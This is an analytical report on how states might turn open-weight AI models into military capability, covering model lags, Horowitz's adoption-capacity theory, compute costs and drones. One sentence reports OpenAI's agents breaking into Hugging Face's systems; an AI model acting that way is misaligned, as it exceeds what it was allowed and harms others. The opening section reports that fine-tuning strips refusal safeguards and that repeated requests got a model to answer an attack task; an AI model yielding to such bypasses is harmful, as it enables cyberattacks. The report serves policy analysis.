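# Which states can turn openly released AI models into military advantage

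## Open-weight models and why their military use is disputed

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. A language model's weights are numbers that start out random, and training gradually adjusts them using enormous amounts of text until the model's predictions are good. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone with the file and a large enough computer can use the model.

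Defence ministries can download open-weight models as easily as students can. A general-purpose model that helps with essays can also summarize intelligence reports, translate intercepted messages, write software and look for security flaws in computer networks. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about how much militaries gain from these uses.

### What a downloader can do

The usual alternative is a hosted model, which stays on its developer's servers. Users reach it over the internet, so the developer can monitor how they use it, block requests, ban customers or withdraw the model. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra work this way. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that monitoring, content filters and user bans all depend on control over access. A developer that publishes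 a model's weights permanently gives up that control.

Downloading an open-weight model takes little skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, the site where developers post most open models, provides the files for the Chinese company's largest model, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The page also gives two commands, one to install the software that runs the model and one to start it. At one byte per weight, the files would total roughly 2.8 terabytes, so running the model requires a cluster of data-center chips rather than an office computer.

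Inference means running a trained model to get answers, as distinct from training it. Whoever runs inference on their own machines can disconnect them from the internet, so that no questions, documents or answers go back to the company that made the model. This suits an intelligence staff, which has to keep them secret.

The downloader can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialized set of data, such as a navy's maintenance manuals or text in a language that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, but the US government's testing center, CAISI (2026), concluded after assessing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that users who host a model themselves can get around such safeguards, even if the safeguards hold up well against clever prompting. When another Chinese model, DeepSeek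 V4-Pro, declined an attack task, AISI's testers got an answer simply by repeating the request a few times.

Developers cannot take back copies of an open-weight model once others have downloaded them, so Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models come with "no undo button". A licence can forbid military use, but they judge such terms hard to enforce, citing the alleged use of Meta's Llama models in Chinese military projects that the licence prohibited. The best-known alleged case is a chatbot named ChatBIT. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek have since loosened their terms, moving during 2025 to standard software licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution.

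Özcan and colleagues distinguish open-weight models from open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Without those, a user cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A state that downloads such a model can adapt it, but to get a much better one it must wait for someone else's next release or find the means to train its own.

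### Who publishes the strongest open models

As of early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released the weights on November 4. The strongest American one is Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far each trails the best hosted models. For each open model, he counted the days since a publicly available hosted model first reached the same score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By this measure, on December 3 Kimi was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind.

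The lag grows every day until a better open model is released. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and Raschka estimates that several earlier flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind at launch. His method counts only models that the public can use, so open models are probably further behind the ones leading companies use internally.

Other measurements differ by a few months, partly because they test different skills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in early 2026 on an index that combines many tests. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, roughly matched a hosted American model from six months earlier in overall ability, and one from four months earlier on cyber tasks. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten through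 most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on such tasks.

How open models compare with hosted ones depends on the test. Amazon (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 percent on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, ahead of Anthropic's hosted Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On a set of scientific tasks, Kimi scored 35.7 and GPT-6 Astra 67.9. Amazon also built a private test from work across its own businesses and kept those tasks out of training. On that test, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Amazon's Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon has a model to promote and chose the private tasks itself, so Ergo's lead over Kimi deserves some suspicion. Ergo's twenty-point deficit to Opus 5.5 is more credible because it does not favor Amazon. It is also probably more relevant to a military, because headquarters work looks more like unfamiliar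 internal tasks than like a public benchmark that every developer has studied.

Chinese companies quickly took the lead in open models. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that many Chinese labs began by building on Llama. By December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers. American limits on chip exports had pushed Chinese developers towards models that need less computing power, which also makes them cheaper for others to run, and researchers at those labs saw open release as a way to earn standing abroad. They have kept the lead since. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, listed the rivals from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI that it had passed on Artificial Analysis's main index. Mozilla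 counted seven Chinese open-weight models among the ten most used in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models.

### The two claims

Those who want to restrict open releases argue that publishing a model gives rivals a military capability they could not build. Training a leading model takes scarce chips, a lot of money and a small pool of unusually skilled people. A government without these cannot make such a model, but once someone else publishes one, it pays only to run its copy. Özcan and colleagues warn that open releases can lower the barrier to misuse for well-resourced actors, a description that fits a state better than a lone criminal.

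The best evidence for this view comes from cyber operations, where a model can do much of the work itself once it has a computer and a connection. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested Kimi on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. Kimi did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a hosted Anthropic model from June, though neither completed the hardest network. Attempts are also inexpensive. In July, AISI estimated that one long run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 with the older hosted models that GLM-5.2 matched. Simulated networks are easier to break into than real ones with people defending them. Still, a state that could never have trained a model like Mythos 5 could download a rough equal for this kind of work about five months later.

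The opposing claim is that weights are rarely what a military lacks. An army with an excellent model has gained only a chatbot if it has no digital record of its own ammunition stocks, no secure link to its forward units and no staff officers who can tell a good answer from a plausible one. China, the rival that worries Washington most, can also do without American weights, since Chinese companies lead in open models and units of its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are already seeking systems that run DeepSeek's models. In a 2024 report on open weights, the US Commerce Department preferred monitoring them to restricting them.

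Published weights can shift a military balance only if they reach a state that lacks the money or chips to train a comparable model but is capable enough to use one. China can train its own, so a foreign release saves it some money and time. A state with no working military data network and no engineers cannot put the model to use. The dispute is over how many states fall between these two cases, and whether models are becoming good enough to make up for some of the missing skill.

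Much of the American debate assumed that American companies would be helping China, but the help now flows in several directions. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the predecessor of its current model, in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that companies and governments would be able to customize it and run it on their own systems. That includes the governments of Iran and Russia as well as those of India and Brazil, and it includes Americans. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the American company Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. All of these users would still have had Kimi, which is stronger than Amazon's Ergo, if Amazon had kept Ergo's weights private.

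### Absorption and the binding constraint

A state absorbs a model when it brings the model into regular military use so that its units or staffs perform measurably better. Downloading a model or running a successful trial does not count. The binding constraint is the missing input that currently limits the result, so adding more of any other input changes little.

Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model to draft discharge letters, the summaries that patients take home. The trial letters read well, but the model cannot reach the old database that holds the patient records, so somebody has to copy the notes across by hand. The hospital's computers could produce 500 letters a day and the doctors could check 200, but the hand-copying allows only 40, so the hospital sends out 40. A better model or a second server would not raise that number. Once a technician connects the model to the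 database, output rises to 200 and the doctors' time becomes the constraint. The hospital has then absorbed the model, and its managers can show this by counting letters.

Organizations are more flexible than this arithmetic assumes, because they can often trade one input for another. For example, a smaller model needs fewer chips. According to Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. Whether a 23-point gap matters depends on the task.

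Ordinary companies also seem to get stuck the way the hospital did. In a 2026 survey of software developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, open models reached regular use in a working product 12 percentage points less often than hosted ones. Of 1,411 respondents, 27 percent named the cost of infrastructure and computing as a challenge, 23 percent the complexity of deployment, and only 17 percent inadequate model performance. Larger companies did no better than small ones at getting open models into regular use, which suggests that money alone does not solve the problem. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has a motive to blame the tools around the models instead of the models. Software firms also have an easier task than armies, because no enemy is trying to jam their networks or poison their data.

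An armed force's ability to benefit from an open model might be limited by computing power, data, integration, doctrine or people. Computing power means the chips and electricity for inference and fine-tuning. The data that matter are mostly the force's own, such as its reports, imagery and maintenance records, because a general model contains little information about a particular brigade's equipment or the enemy that brigade faces. Integration means connecting the model to sensors, databases, networks, weapons and staff routines so that people use its output. Doctrine, a military's agreed principles for how its forces fight, governs whether and how fast a commander may act on that output. The people include engineers who keep the system running and officers who have worked with it long enough to know when it is wrong.

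## Why some militaries adopt new technology and others do not

Armies with the same equipment can get very different results from it. In 1940 Britain, France and Germany all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. Germany won the Battle of France largely because its commanders had worked out how to use them together in fast, concentrated attacks, a method known as blitzkrieg. In the mid-nineteenth century, railways, rifles and the telegraph reached every country in Europe at about the same time. The Prussian army was the first to combine them to move large forces quickly, and other armies had to reorganize before they could do the same.

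Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, uses both examples in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Open-weight models create a similar situation, since rival states can run identical files and still differ in what they gain from them. Horowitz proposed a general explanation for such differences in 2010. It has weaknesses, but its predictions are specific enough to check.

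### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) sets out a theory of major military innovations, meaning big changes in how leading militaries fight. A new weapon does not count until forces also change how they fight. Other states begin to react at what Horowitz calls the demonstration point, when someone first uses the innovation in a way that reveals roughly what it can do. For nuclear weapons, this was the bombing of Hiroshima. Each state can then try to adopt or counter the innovation, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral.

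Adoption capacity is a state's ability to pay for an innovation and to reorganize around it. Horowitz calls the money an innovation requires its financial intensity, which depends on its unit cost and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Commercial technology usually spreads faster because companies have their own reasons to build it. Nineteenth-century railways spread largely because shipping goods was profitable, and the dense networks made it hard for any one army to keep an advantage in moving troops by rail. Stealth technology is expensive and complex and has no civilian market, so few states have managed to copy it.

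Organizational capital is a military's ability to change how it recruits, trains, promotes and fights in order to use an innovation. It is much harder to measure than cost. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz compares it to the organizational capital of a company, which analysts estimate by subtracting the value of the company's physical assets from its stock market value. Armed forces have no share price, so he looks at how much of a military's budget goes to research and experiments, how narrowly it defines its main task, and how old it is.

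Militaries that define their job narrowly find it harder to change because their people come to confuse the goal with their usual way of reaching it. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz gives the example of US Army commanders in Vietnam, who saw their task as applying overwhelming firepower and measured success by counting enemy bodies. This made it harder for them to learn how to fight an insurgency. The Marine Corps, which defines its job more broadly, should in principle adapt more easily.

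A military's age is the number of years since its state last changed regime or lost a major war, so a very old army can count as young if it recently lost such a war. Horowitz reasons that as an organization ages, it gains more people who can block a decision and more members who owe their rank to skills that an innovation would make less valuable.

An innovation can require a little or a lot of money and a little or a lot of reorganization, which makes four combinations. The table gives the predictions for each, as summarized in Lin-Greenberg's *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a 2024 course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

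| Cost | Reorganization | Speed of spread | Effect on the balance of power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Little | Fast | Small and brief | Chemical weapons |
| High | Little | Medium | Tends to favor states that are already powerful | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | A lot | Medium | Threatens existing powers; early adopters lead for longer | Blitzkrieg |
| High | A lot | Slow | Large and long-lasting; early adopters lead for longer | Carrier warfare |

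Horowitz predicts that cheap innovations requiring a lot of reorganization can hurt strong states, because wealth gives little advantage in adopting them and successful forces are the most committed to their existing methods. He draws on studies of the disk-drive and semiconductor industries, where leading firms were good at improving their products but often bad at switching to new ones that required different routines.

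### Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons

The British Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. The British were the best in the world at using battleships, and their officers saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for the battleships' guns. American and Japanese officers, whose navies had less invested in battleships, realized that a carrier could be a mobile airfield and attack by itself. This change of mind was difficult because admirals who had made their careers on battleships dominated many navies.

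Navies that understood carrier warfare still found it hard to conduct. A carrier's crew has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. In 2018 Horowitz wrote that China's navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent. Most states never tried to build carriers. Horowitz found that far more countries chose to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

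This fits the prediction of slow spread and a long lead for the first states to succeed, although the result depends partly on what counts as success. According to a critique in the Yale Review of International Studies, Horowitz counts only something like a full American carrier group, which excludes France's smaller carrier. It would be better to treat adoption as a matter of degree, including for AI models, since a staff that uses one only for translation has adopted it, but only slightly.

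Nuclear weapons are expensive, but they require much less reorganization. Even a crude bomb gives a state enormous power, and a government can build up a nuclear program gradually and still end up with something valuable. For a long time the cost kept most states from getting nuclear weapons, which widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Many states that could have afforded them chose to rely on American protection instead. As knowledge spread and more scientists gained experience, the cost fell and more states acquired them.

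Much of the dispute over open-weight models is about whether they are more like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. A poor state that was given a working nuclear weapon would immediately become much more powerful, but one given an aircraft carrier could not use it properly.

### Measuring organizational capital in advance

Explaining adoption by organizational capital can easily become circular. If analysts treat a navy's mastery of carriers as proof that it had plenty of organizational capital, no outcome can count against the theory. The Yale Review of International Studies raises this objection, arguing that Horowitz leaves the concept too vague to measure properly. To avoid circularity, Horowitz measures an organization's capital in the period just before the innovation appears, so that the measurement cannot depend on the result. A researcher can look up an army's research budget,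 its mission statements and the date of its last lost war before knowing how it will handle a new technology.

Horowitz tested this idea on terrorist groups, using data from 1968 to 2006. Suicide bombing is cheap, at an estimated $150 per bomb in a figure he cites, but it requires a group to recruit and train people differently and to persuade them to accept certain death. Several leading groups from before the 1980s, including the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt the tactic, while younger groups often did. Al-Qaeda had money, recruits and weapons, but it still sent people to learn from Hezbollah before its 1998 embassy bombings. Horowitz had no reliable data on the groups' research spending or on how they defined their tasks, so his statistical test relied mainly on their age.

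Two other political scientists, Andrea and Mauro Gilli, reran the analysis in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that the case does not support the theory once they correct the analysis's design. After Horowitz defended his work, they pointed out in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015) that he had calculated each group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted only one year would count as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups in his data that adopted suicide attacks, 18 formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some of these may have formed because their founders already wanted to use the tactic, in which case their youth would not show that they were flexible.

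Horowitz answered that the relevant measure is whether a group formed before or after suicide attacks first appeared in the early 1980s. The Gillis replied that this measures what a group had seen others do, not how rigid it was. They also objected that he treated every group that did not adopt the tactic as unable to, although some may not have wanted to. To allow for motive, they added a measure of how heavily mechanized each group's opponent was, reasoning that groups facing stronger armies have more reason to turn to suicide attacks. With that measure included, the key variable in Horowitz's theory was not statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz disputed the mechanization measure too, since most suicide attacks hit fixed targets such as police stations and have little to do with tanks.

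The Gillis' objections are convincing criticisms of this test, but they do not show that organization is unimportant. The Gillis themselves say it matters for military innovations in general, and in another article they used Horowitz's work to argue that organizational difficulties limit the spread of drone warfare. Both of their main objections also apply to AI. A drone unit that an army founded last year is young and probably uses a lot of AI, but the army founded it for that purpose. An army that has not deployed a language model may see no need for one.

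The Yale Review of International Studies notes that Horowitz's measure of organizational capital leaves out how well educated the workforce is. This omission may matter little for infantry tactics, but it is a serious gap for software.

### Horowitz on artificial intelligence

In his 2018 article, Horowitz applied the theory to AI. He argued that AI is an enabling technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile, because many other machines and activities can use it. It can steer vehicles, interpret information such as drone video, and help commanders coordinate an operation. By his definition, the military innovation would be a new way of fighting that AI makes possible rather than AI itself, and he had not yet seen an example.

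In one of two possible futures Horowitz described, the AI that militaries need is close to what companies sell to civilians. It spreads quickly because firms in many countries can profit by imitating each other, and nobody keeps a technical lead for long. Horowitz compared this to the competition over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century, which involved many countries, unlike the space race between two governments. With AI of similar quality on all sides, armies might compete by fielding more machines, or by designing and training their forces better to use them.

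Horowitz expected open-source development to speed this up, citing TensorFlow, a set of software tools for building AI models that Google released in 2015. Open-weight models go further, because a state using TensorFlow still had to train its own model, whereas a state that downloads weights gets a model that is already trained. Horowitz pointed out that training an algorithm takes a lot of computing hardware, but the result is software that others can run with much less.

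If the most important military uses of AI turn out to have no civilian counterpart, most states would struggle to copy the leaders, and the competition would stay among the United States, China and Russia. No company sells a system for coordinating a battle at machine speed, for example. Even where civilian versions exist, as with image recognition, a military version must withstand an enemy who tries to hack it or feed it false data. Some components may not be for sale, and building them may depend on classified information.

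Eight years later, both of Horowitz's scenarios look partly right. General language models are a commercial technology, and the strongest open ones trail the best hosted ones by only a few months. But a published model does not come with a secure connection to a particular army's radars. A state can get the model in the way Horowitz described for civilian AI, then face something closer to his military-only scenario when it tries to use the model in combat.

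Horowitz also noted that some uses of AI require much less reorganization than others. Project Maven, a US military program that uses AI to analyze drone video, was relatively easy to adopt because it did not threaten high-status jobs or change how the services operate. Replacing a small number of expensive crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would do both. The US Air Force, where fighter pilots dominate, has been relatively hesitant about uncrewed aircraft.

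### Rival accounts of how technology spreads

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz expected states to copy each other's successful military methods quickly. In his view, states compete with no higher authority to protect them, so any state that fails to keep up puts itself in danger. If he were right, open release would only speed up imitation that was going to happen anyway. The history of carriers counts against this view, since the Soviet Union did not copy them quickly although it had a strong motive and a large budget. But Waltz's argument accounts for how much a state wants an innovation, which Horowitz largely leaves out. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies. A government under enough pressure may find more money and people than its peacetime budget would suggest.

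Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that poorer states can no longer save time and money on advanced weapons by using research that richer states have already paid for, an "advantage of backwardness" that many scholars have assumed. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to build jet fighters to rival American ones. They attribute the difference to the growing complexity of weapons, which has offset the effects of globalization and better communications. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, a magazine interview (Gady, 2019), they conclude that espionage and reverse engineering help much less than they used to.

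The Gillis' argument that military technology is hard to copy does not apply to open-weight models themselves. An engineer who obtains the plans for a jet engine still has to manufacture it, and small errors can ruin the engine. A copy of a model's weights is exact and performs just as well as the original on the same hardware. The argument still applies to everything around the model. An F-35 fighter has more than 300,000 parts, and a state that uses a language model to plan air operations still has to make it work with many such machines.

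*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) most directly challenges Horowitz's claim that civilian AI would narrow military gaps. It draws on the economic idea of a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, electricity or the computer, which keeps improving, finds uses almost everywhere, and depends on changes in other technologies for its full benefit. Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies change armed forces over decades, through many small applications across the whole force and through higher industrial output. They call this a general-purpose military transformation. In their account, the militaries that gain most are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology.

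The main evidence comes from the adoption of electricity. Around 1900, popular writers predicted electric rays that would destroy armies. Armed forces instead got searchlights, telephones, radio and electric control of guns, followed by mass production in electrified factories. Progress was slow even in the leading countries. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority aboard ship. Armed forces also struggled to keep skilled people. In the years before 1914, civilian employers paid electricians roughly $100 a month, two and a half times what the US Army paid a sergeant with similar skills.

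Ding and Dafoe compare Britain and Russia. Russia's military was interested in electricity and used radio jamming in combat as early as 1904. Its government sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidized industry, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few trained people. In 1914 German forces destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg and captured about 100,000 men, partly because the Russians had so little signal equipment. One of the two main Russian armies there had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders.

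Russia was poorer than Britain, which might by itself explain why it lagged in electrifying its military. To test this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, a technology from the same period with few other uses. With submarines, Russia came much closer to matching Britain. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships, and Russia's *Bars* class sank eight in 1916 and 1917. Russia also launched the world's first minelaying submarine. Ding and Dafoe argue that a navy could run submarines with a small group of experts, but electrifying a whole military took skilled people in nearly every part of it.

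This comparison is clever, but it is a single case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, and its timetable may not fully apply to AI. They estimate that if AI followed electricity's path, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its major military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That looks slow given how quickly the models have improved, and they cite evidence that such delays have shortened over time. Language models can also help with their own installation, as electricity could not, by writing some of the software that connects them to databases. Ding and Dafoe are more convincing when they predict that many ordinary AI engineers will matter more than a few star researchers, because most of the work lies in adapting general models to specific jobs.

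### What a release changes

In Horowitz's terms, publishing a model's weights lowers financial intensity for every other state, though each still needs computers to run its copy. Publication does not increase organizational capital, because downloading the weights does not change which officers a military promotes, why it promotes them, or its rules on when commanders may act on a staff recommendation.

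Releasing models openly therefore moves military uses of AI from the expensive rows of the table to the cheap ones. Which cheap row a use belongs in depends on how much reorganization it requires. Translating documents or summarizing reports changes few routines, so these uses should spread fast and give no military much of an advantage for long. Uses that change how a force plans and fights should spread more slowly. They could also threaten today's leading militaries, because a smaller, more flexible rival no longer has to match their spending on training models.

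*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), which Hickey wrote while at OpenAI, proposes a way to quantify the gap between having a model and benefiting from it. The paper defines a conversion rate, which is the percentage improvement in military capability divided by the percentage improvement in models' civilian capability that produced it. If a 10 percent civilian improvement produces a 2 percent military improvement, the rate is 0.2. A rate close to 1 would mean that progress in commercial AI improves military capability by almost the same percentage.

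In 2024 Hickey judged the rate of military AI adoption to be low. Models were not reliable enough for many military settings, and militaries had to test them heavily and train people in new ways of working. AI companies also earned most of their money from civilian customers and designed their products for them. In the early years of the computer chip, by contrast, Fairchild Semiconductor got up to 95 percent of its revenue from the military or NASA. Hickey expected adoption to speed up as these barriers fell. He also thought open weights made it easier for more states to adapt models for military use.

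Nobody has measured the rate at which militaries turn released AI models into capability, and doing so would be hard because military capability has no common unit. The idea is still useful, especially if the rate differs between militaries. A state with flexible institutions and many engineers would then gain more from the same release than a state without them. Hickey attributes the low rate partly to the models and partly to their users, and better models will remove only the first set of causes.

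Horowitz's theory, with Ding and Dafoe's addition, predicts that many militaries will soon use open-weight models for office work, with little effect on the balance between them. It also predicts larger gains for a smaller group of states, those that can hire from a large civilian pool of engineers and whose armed forces, before strong open models appeared, already funded experiments, defined their tasks broadly and had few entrenched routines. A state without these strengths is limited by their absence more than by the quality of the model, so a stronger release should make little difference.

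Horowitz estimates how much organizational capital an innovation requires by looking at the first organization that succeeded with it. It is unclear which military, if any, has yet succeeded with a language model, so it is easier to use the theory to rank states by their chances than to estimate how much organizational capital they need.

The two accounts also disagree about some states. Under Horowitz's theory, a small state with a flexible army has a good chance of gaining an advantage even if it has few AI companies, while Ding and Dafoe would expect it to fall behind once it needed AI throughout its forces. The predictions are roughly reversed for a large state with a strong AI industry and a rigid army. If a state with a rigid army and few engineers began to fight noticeably better soon after downloading a strong model, that would count against both accounts and suggest that the model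 itself had supplied some of the missing skill.

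## Computing power and military data

A state that downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay for the specialized processors and electricity needed to run it. That cost grows with the size of the model and the number of users. The state also has to supply the information about its own forces that a general model lacks, such as maintenance records. A rich government can buy processors within months if someone will sell them, but it can't buy ten years of its own records if nobody kept them.

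### Why a free model costs money to run

A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. To produce each token, the computer reads billions of weights from memory and calculates with them. Ordinary computer memory delivers the weights too slowly for most purposes, so operators keep them in the much faster memory of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The amount of this memory a model needs determines the smallest machine that can run it at a useful speed.

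Working out how much memory a model needs takes one multiplication:

memory for the weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers usually train a model with two bytes for each weight. Engineers can then quantize the weights, rounding them to one byte or half a byte, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each and 500 GB at half a byte. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so a military needs at least seven H100s just to hold the half-byte weights.

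In practice the machine needs more memory than the weights take up, because it also stores working data for every conversation in progress, and this data grows as the conversation gets longer. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* describes a setup for Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model with about a trillion weights, that uses four of the newer B200 chips and stores each weight in half a byte. The chips have up to 192 GB each, or 768 GB together, so the weights leave about a third of the memory free.

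The strongest open models are even larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights at half a byte each, or 1.4 terabytes (TB). In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reported that the actual download was 1.56 TB. Part of the difference comes from the storage format, which adds a shared scaling number for every 32 weights, and the rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stores more precisely. Holding the weights would take twenty H100s.

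Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its weights belong to separate groups, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time, so only 104 billion weights are active for any one token. This greatly reduces calculation but saves no memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token needs them. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of free software for running language models, K3 needs eight Nvidia B300s, with 288 GB of memory each, or sixteen B200s. Eight B200s have 1,536 GB of memory, just short of the 1,561 GB the weights take up. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of weights because Moonshot made it by training K3 further.

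A military that cannot get this hardware can choose a smaller model, such as the 31-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4. HotHardware's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs* reports that this model fits on a single H100 without rounding its weights, and that rounded versions, which perform somewhat worse, can run on gaming cards. Google says the model beats several open models with about four times as many weights.

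| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB at two bytes, about 16 GB at half a byte | One H100, or one 24 GB gaming card |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 1 trillion | About 500 GB at half a byte | Four B200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB at roughly half a byte | Eight B300s or sixteen B200s |

### From one user to a headquarters

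In vLLM's test, Kimi K3 running on sixteen B300-generation GPUs generates 118 tokens per second for a single user. That is roughly 90 words per second, faster than anyone can read. The speed rises to 370 tokens per second when a small helper model predicts several tokens ahead and K3 checks the predictions. Operators normally process many people's requests together, because giving one person so much hardware is wasteful. Each person then waits longer, but the GPUs do more work in total.

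The cloud company Lambda tested K3 on two servers with eight B200s each. It sent 32 requests at a time, each with 8,192 tokens of input (about 6,000 words) and a requested reply of 2,048 tokens. Each request received about nine tokens per second, so a reply took a little under four minutes. Together, the servers produced 298 tokens per second, or about 520 replies an hour.

At that rate, two servers could just about support a headquarters where 500 officers each sent one long document an hour. A defence ministry with 50,000 staff working the same way would need about 95 such pairs, or some 1,500 GPUs. Real offices send many shorter requests, which need less computing power, but they send most of them during the same few hours. Demand would grow much faster if officers used the model as an agent, which works through a task in many steps by itself. If one task took a hundred long requests,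 two servers would finish about five tasks an hour. Software that reuses text the model has already processed would increase that number.

The length of requests greatly affects processing speed. The technology company OpenZeka got roughly 1,800 tokens per second from K3 on a single server with eight B300s, about six times Lambda's total, but the 64 requests it sent at once were each only about a hundred words long. The hardware also differed, so the comparison is rough. Intelligence staff read long documents, so their costs would probably be closer to Lambda's.

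The cloud provider Hyperstack ran K3 on rented hardware for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. That is about a tenth of one percent of the budget of a country that spends $500 million a year on defence. However, the price is for spare machines that the provider can take back at short notice, and an intelligence staff that sends secret documents to someone else's data center loses the privacy that made open weights attractive. A state that buys its own server must also power it. A server with eight B300s draws about 14 kilowatts before cooling, which is easy to supply in a capital city but hard to supply in a command post that moves every few days.

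Almost any government can afford to run one strong model for a few hundred people if it can obtain the chips. Running it for a whole armed force takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and export controls make those much harder for some states to buy.

### Computers small enough for a drone

A drone cannot carry a server, and enemy jamming can cut its radio link to one on the ground. A drone that has to act without a pilot therefore needs a computer on board, which uses up weight that could go to the battery or the explosive. Nvidia leads this market with its Jetson boards. The Jetson Orin Nano, one of the smaller ones, has 8 GB of memory and uses at most 25 watts.

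The same arithmetic shows why a language model is poorly suited to such a board. A small model with eight billion weights takes up 4 GB if each weight is stored in half a byte. The board can read about 100 GB from memory per second and has to read all 4 GB for every token, so it can produce at most 25 tokens per second. A hundred-word description of what the camera sees would take more than five seconds, during which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres.

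Steckler (2026), a former US Army aviation officer who interviewed American and Ukrainian specialists, reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the best object-detection models on small devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than laboratory versions. He also reports that models capable of reasoning are far too slow for battle. Most drones in Ukraine still depend on a human pilot. Their AI does narrower jobs, such as recognizing a vehicle or steering towards a chosen target after the radio link fails. These jobs need much smaller models than Kimi or even Gemma.

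Even small computers become expensive at the scale of the war in Ukraine. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone, and Steckler estimates that Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day. Putting a module on every drone would cost about $1 billion a year.

Russian and Ukrainian drones have both carried Nvidia's Jetson boards, which Russia gets through grey markets (resellers outside the manufacturer's approved channels). Nvidia sells the boards for robots, cameras and student projects, so a reseller can buy a few thousand without attracting much attention. Steckler does not estimate how many reach Russia. Grey markets can probably supply enough for testing and for the more valuable drones, but finding thousands every day would be much harder.

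### The Chinese military's requests for chips

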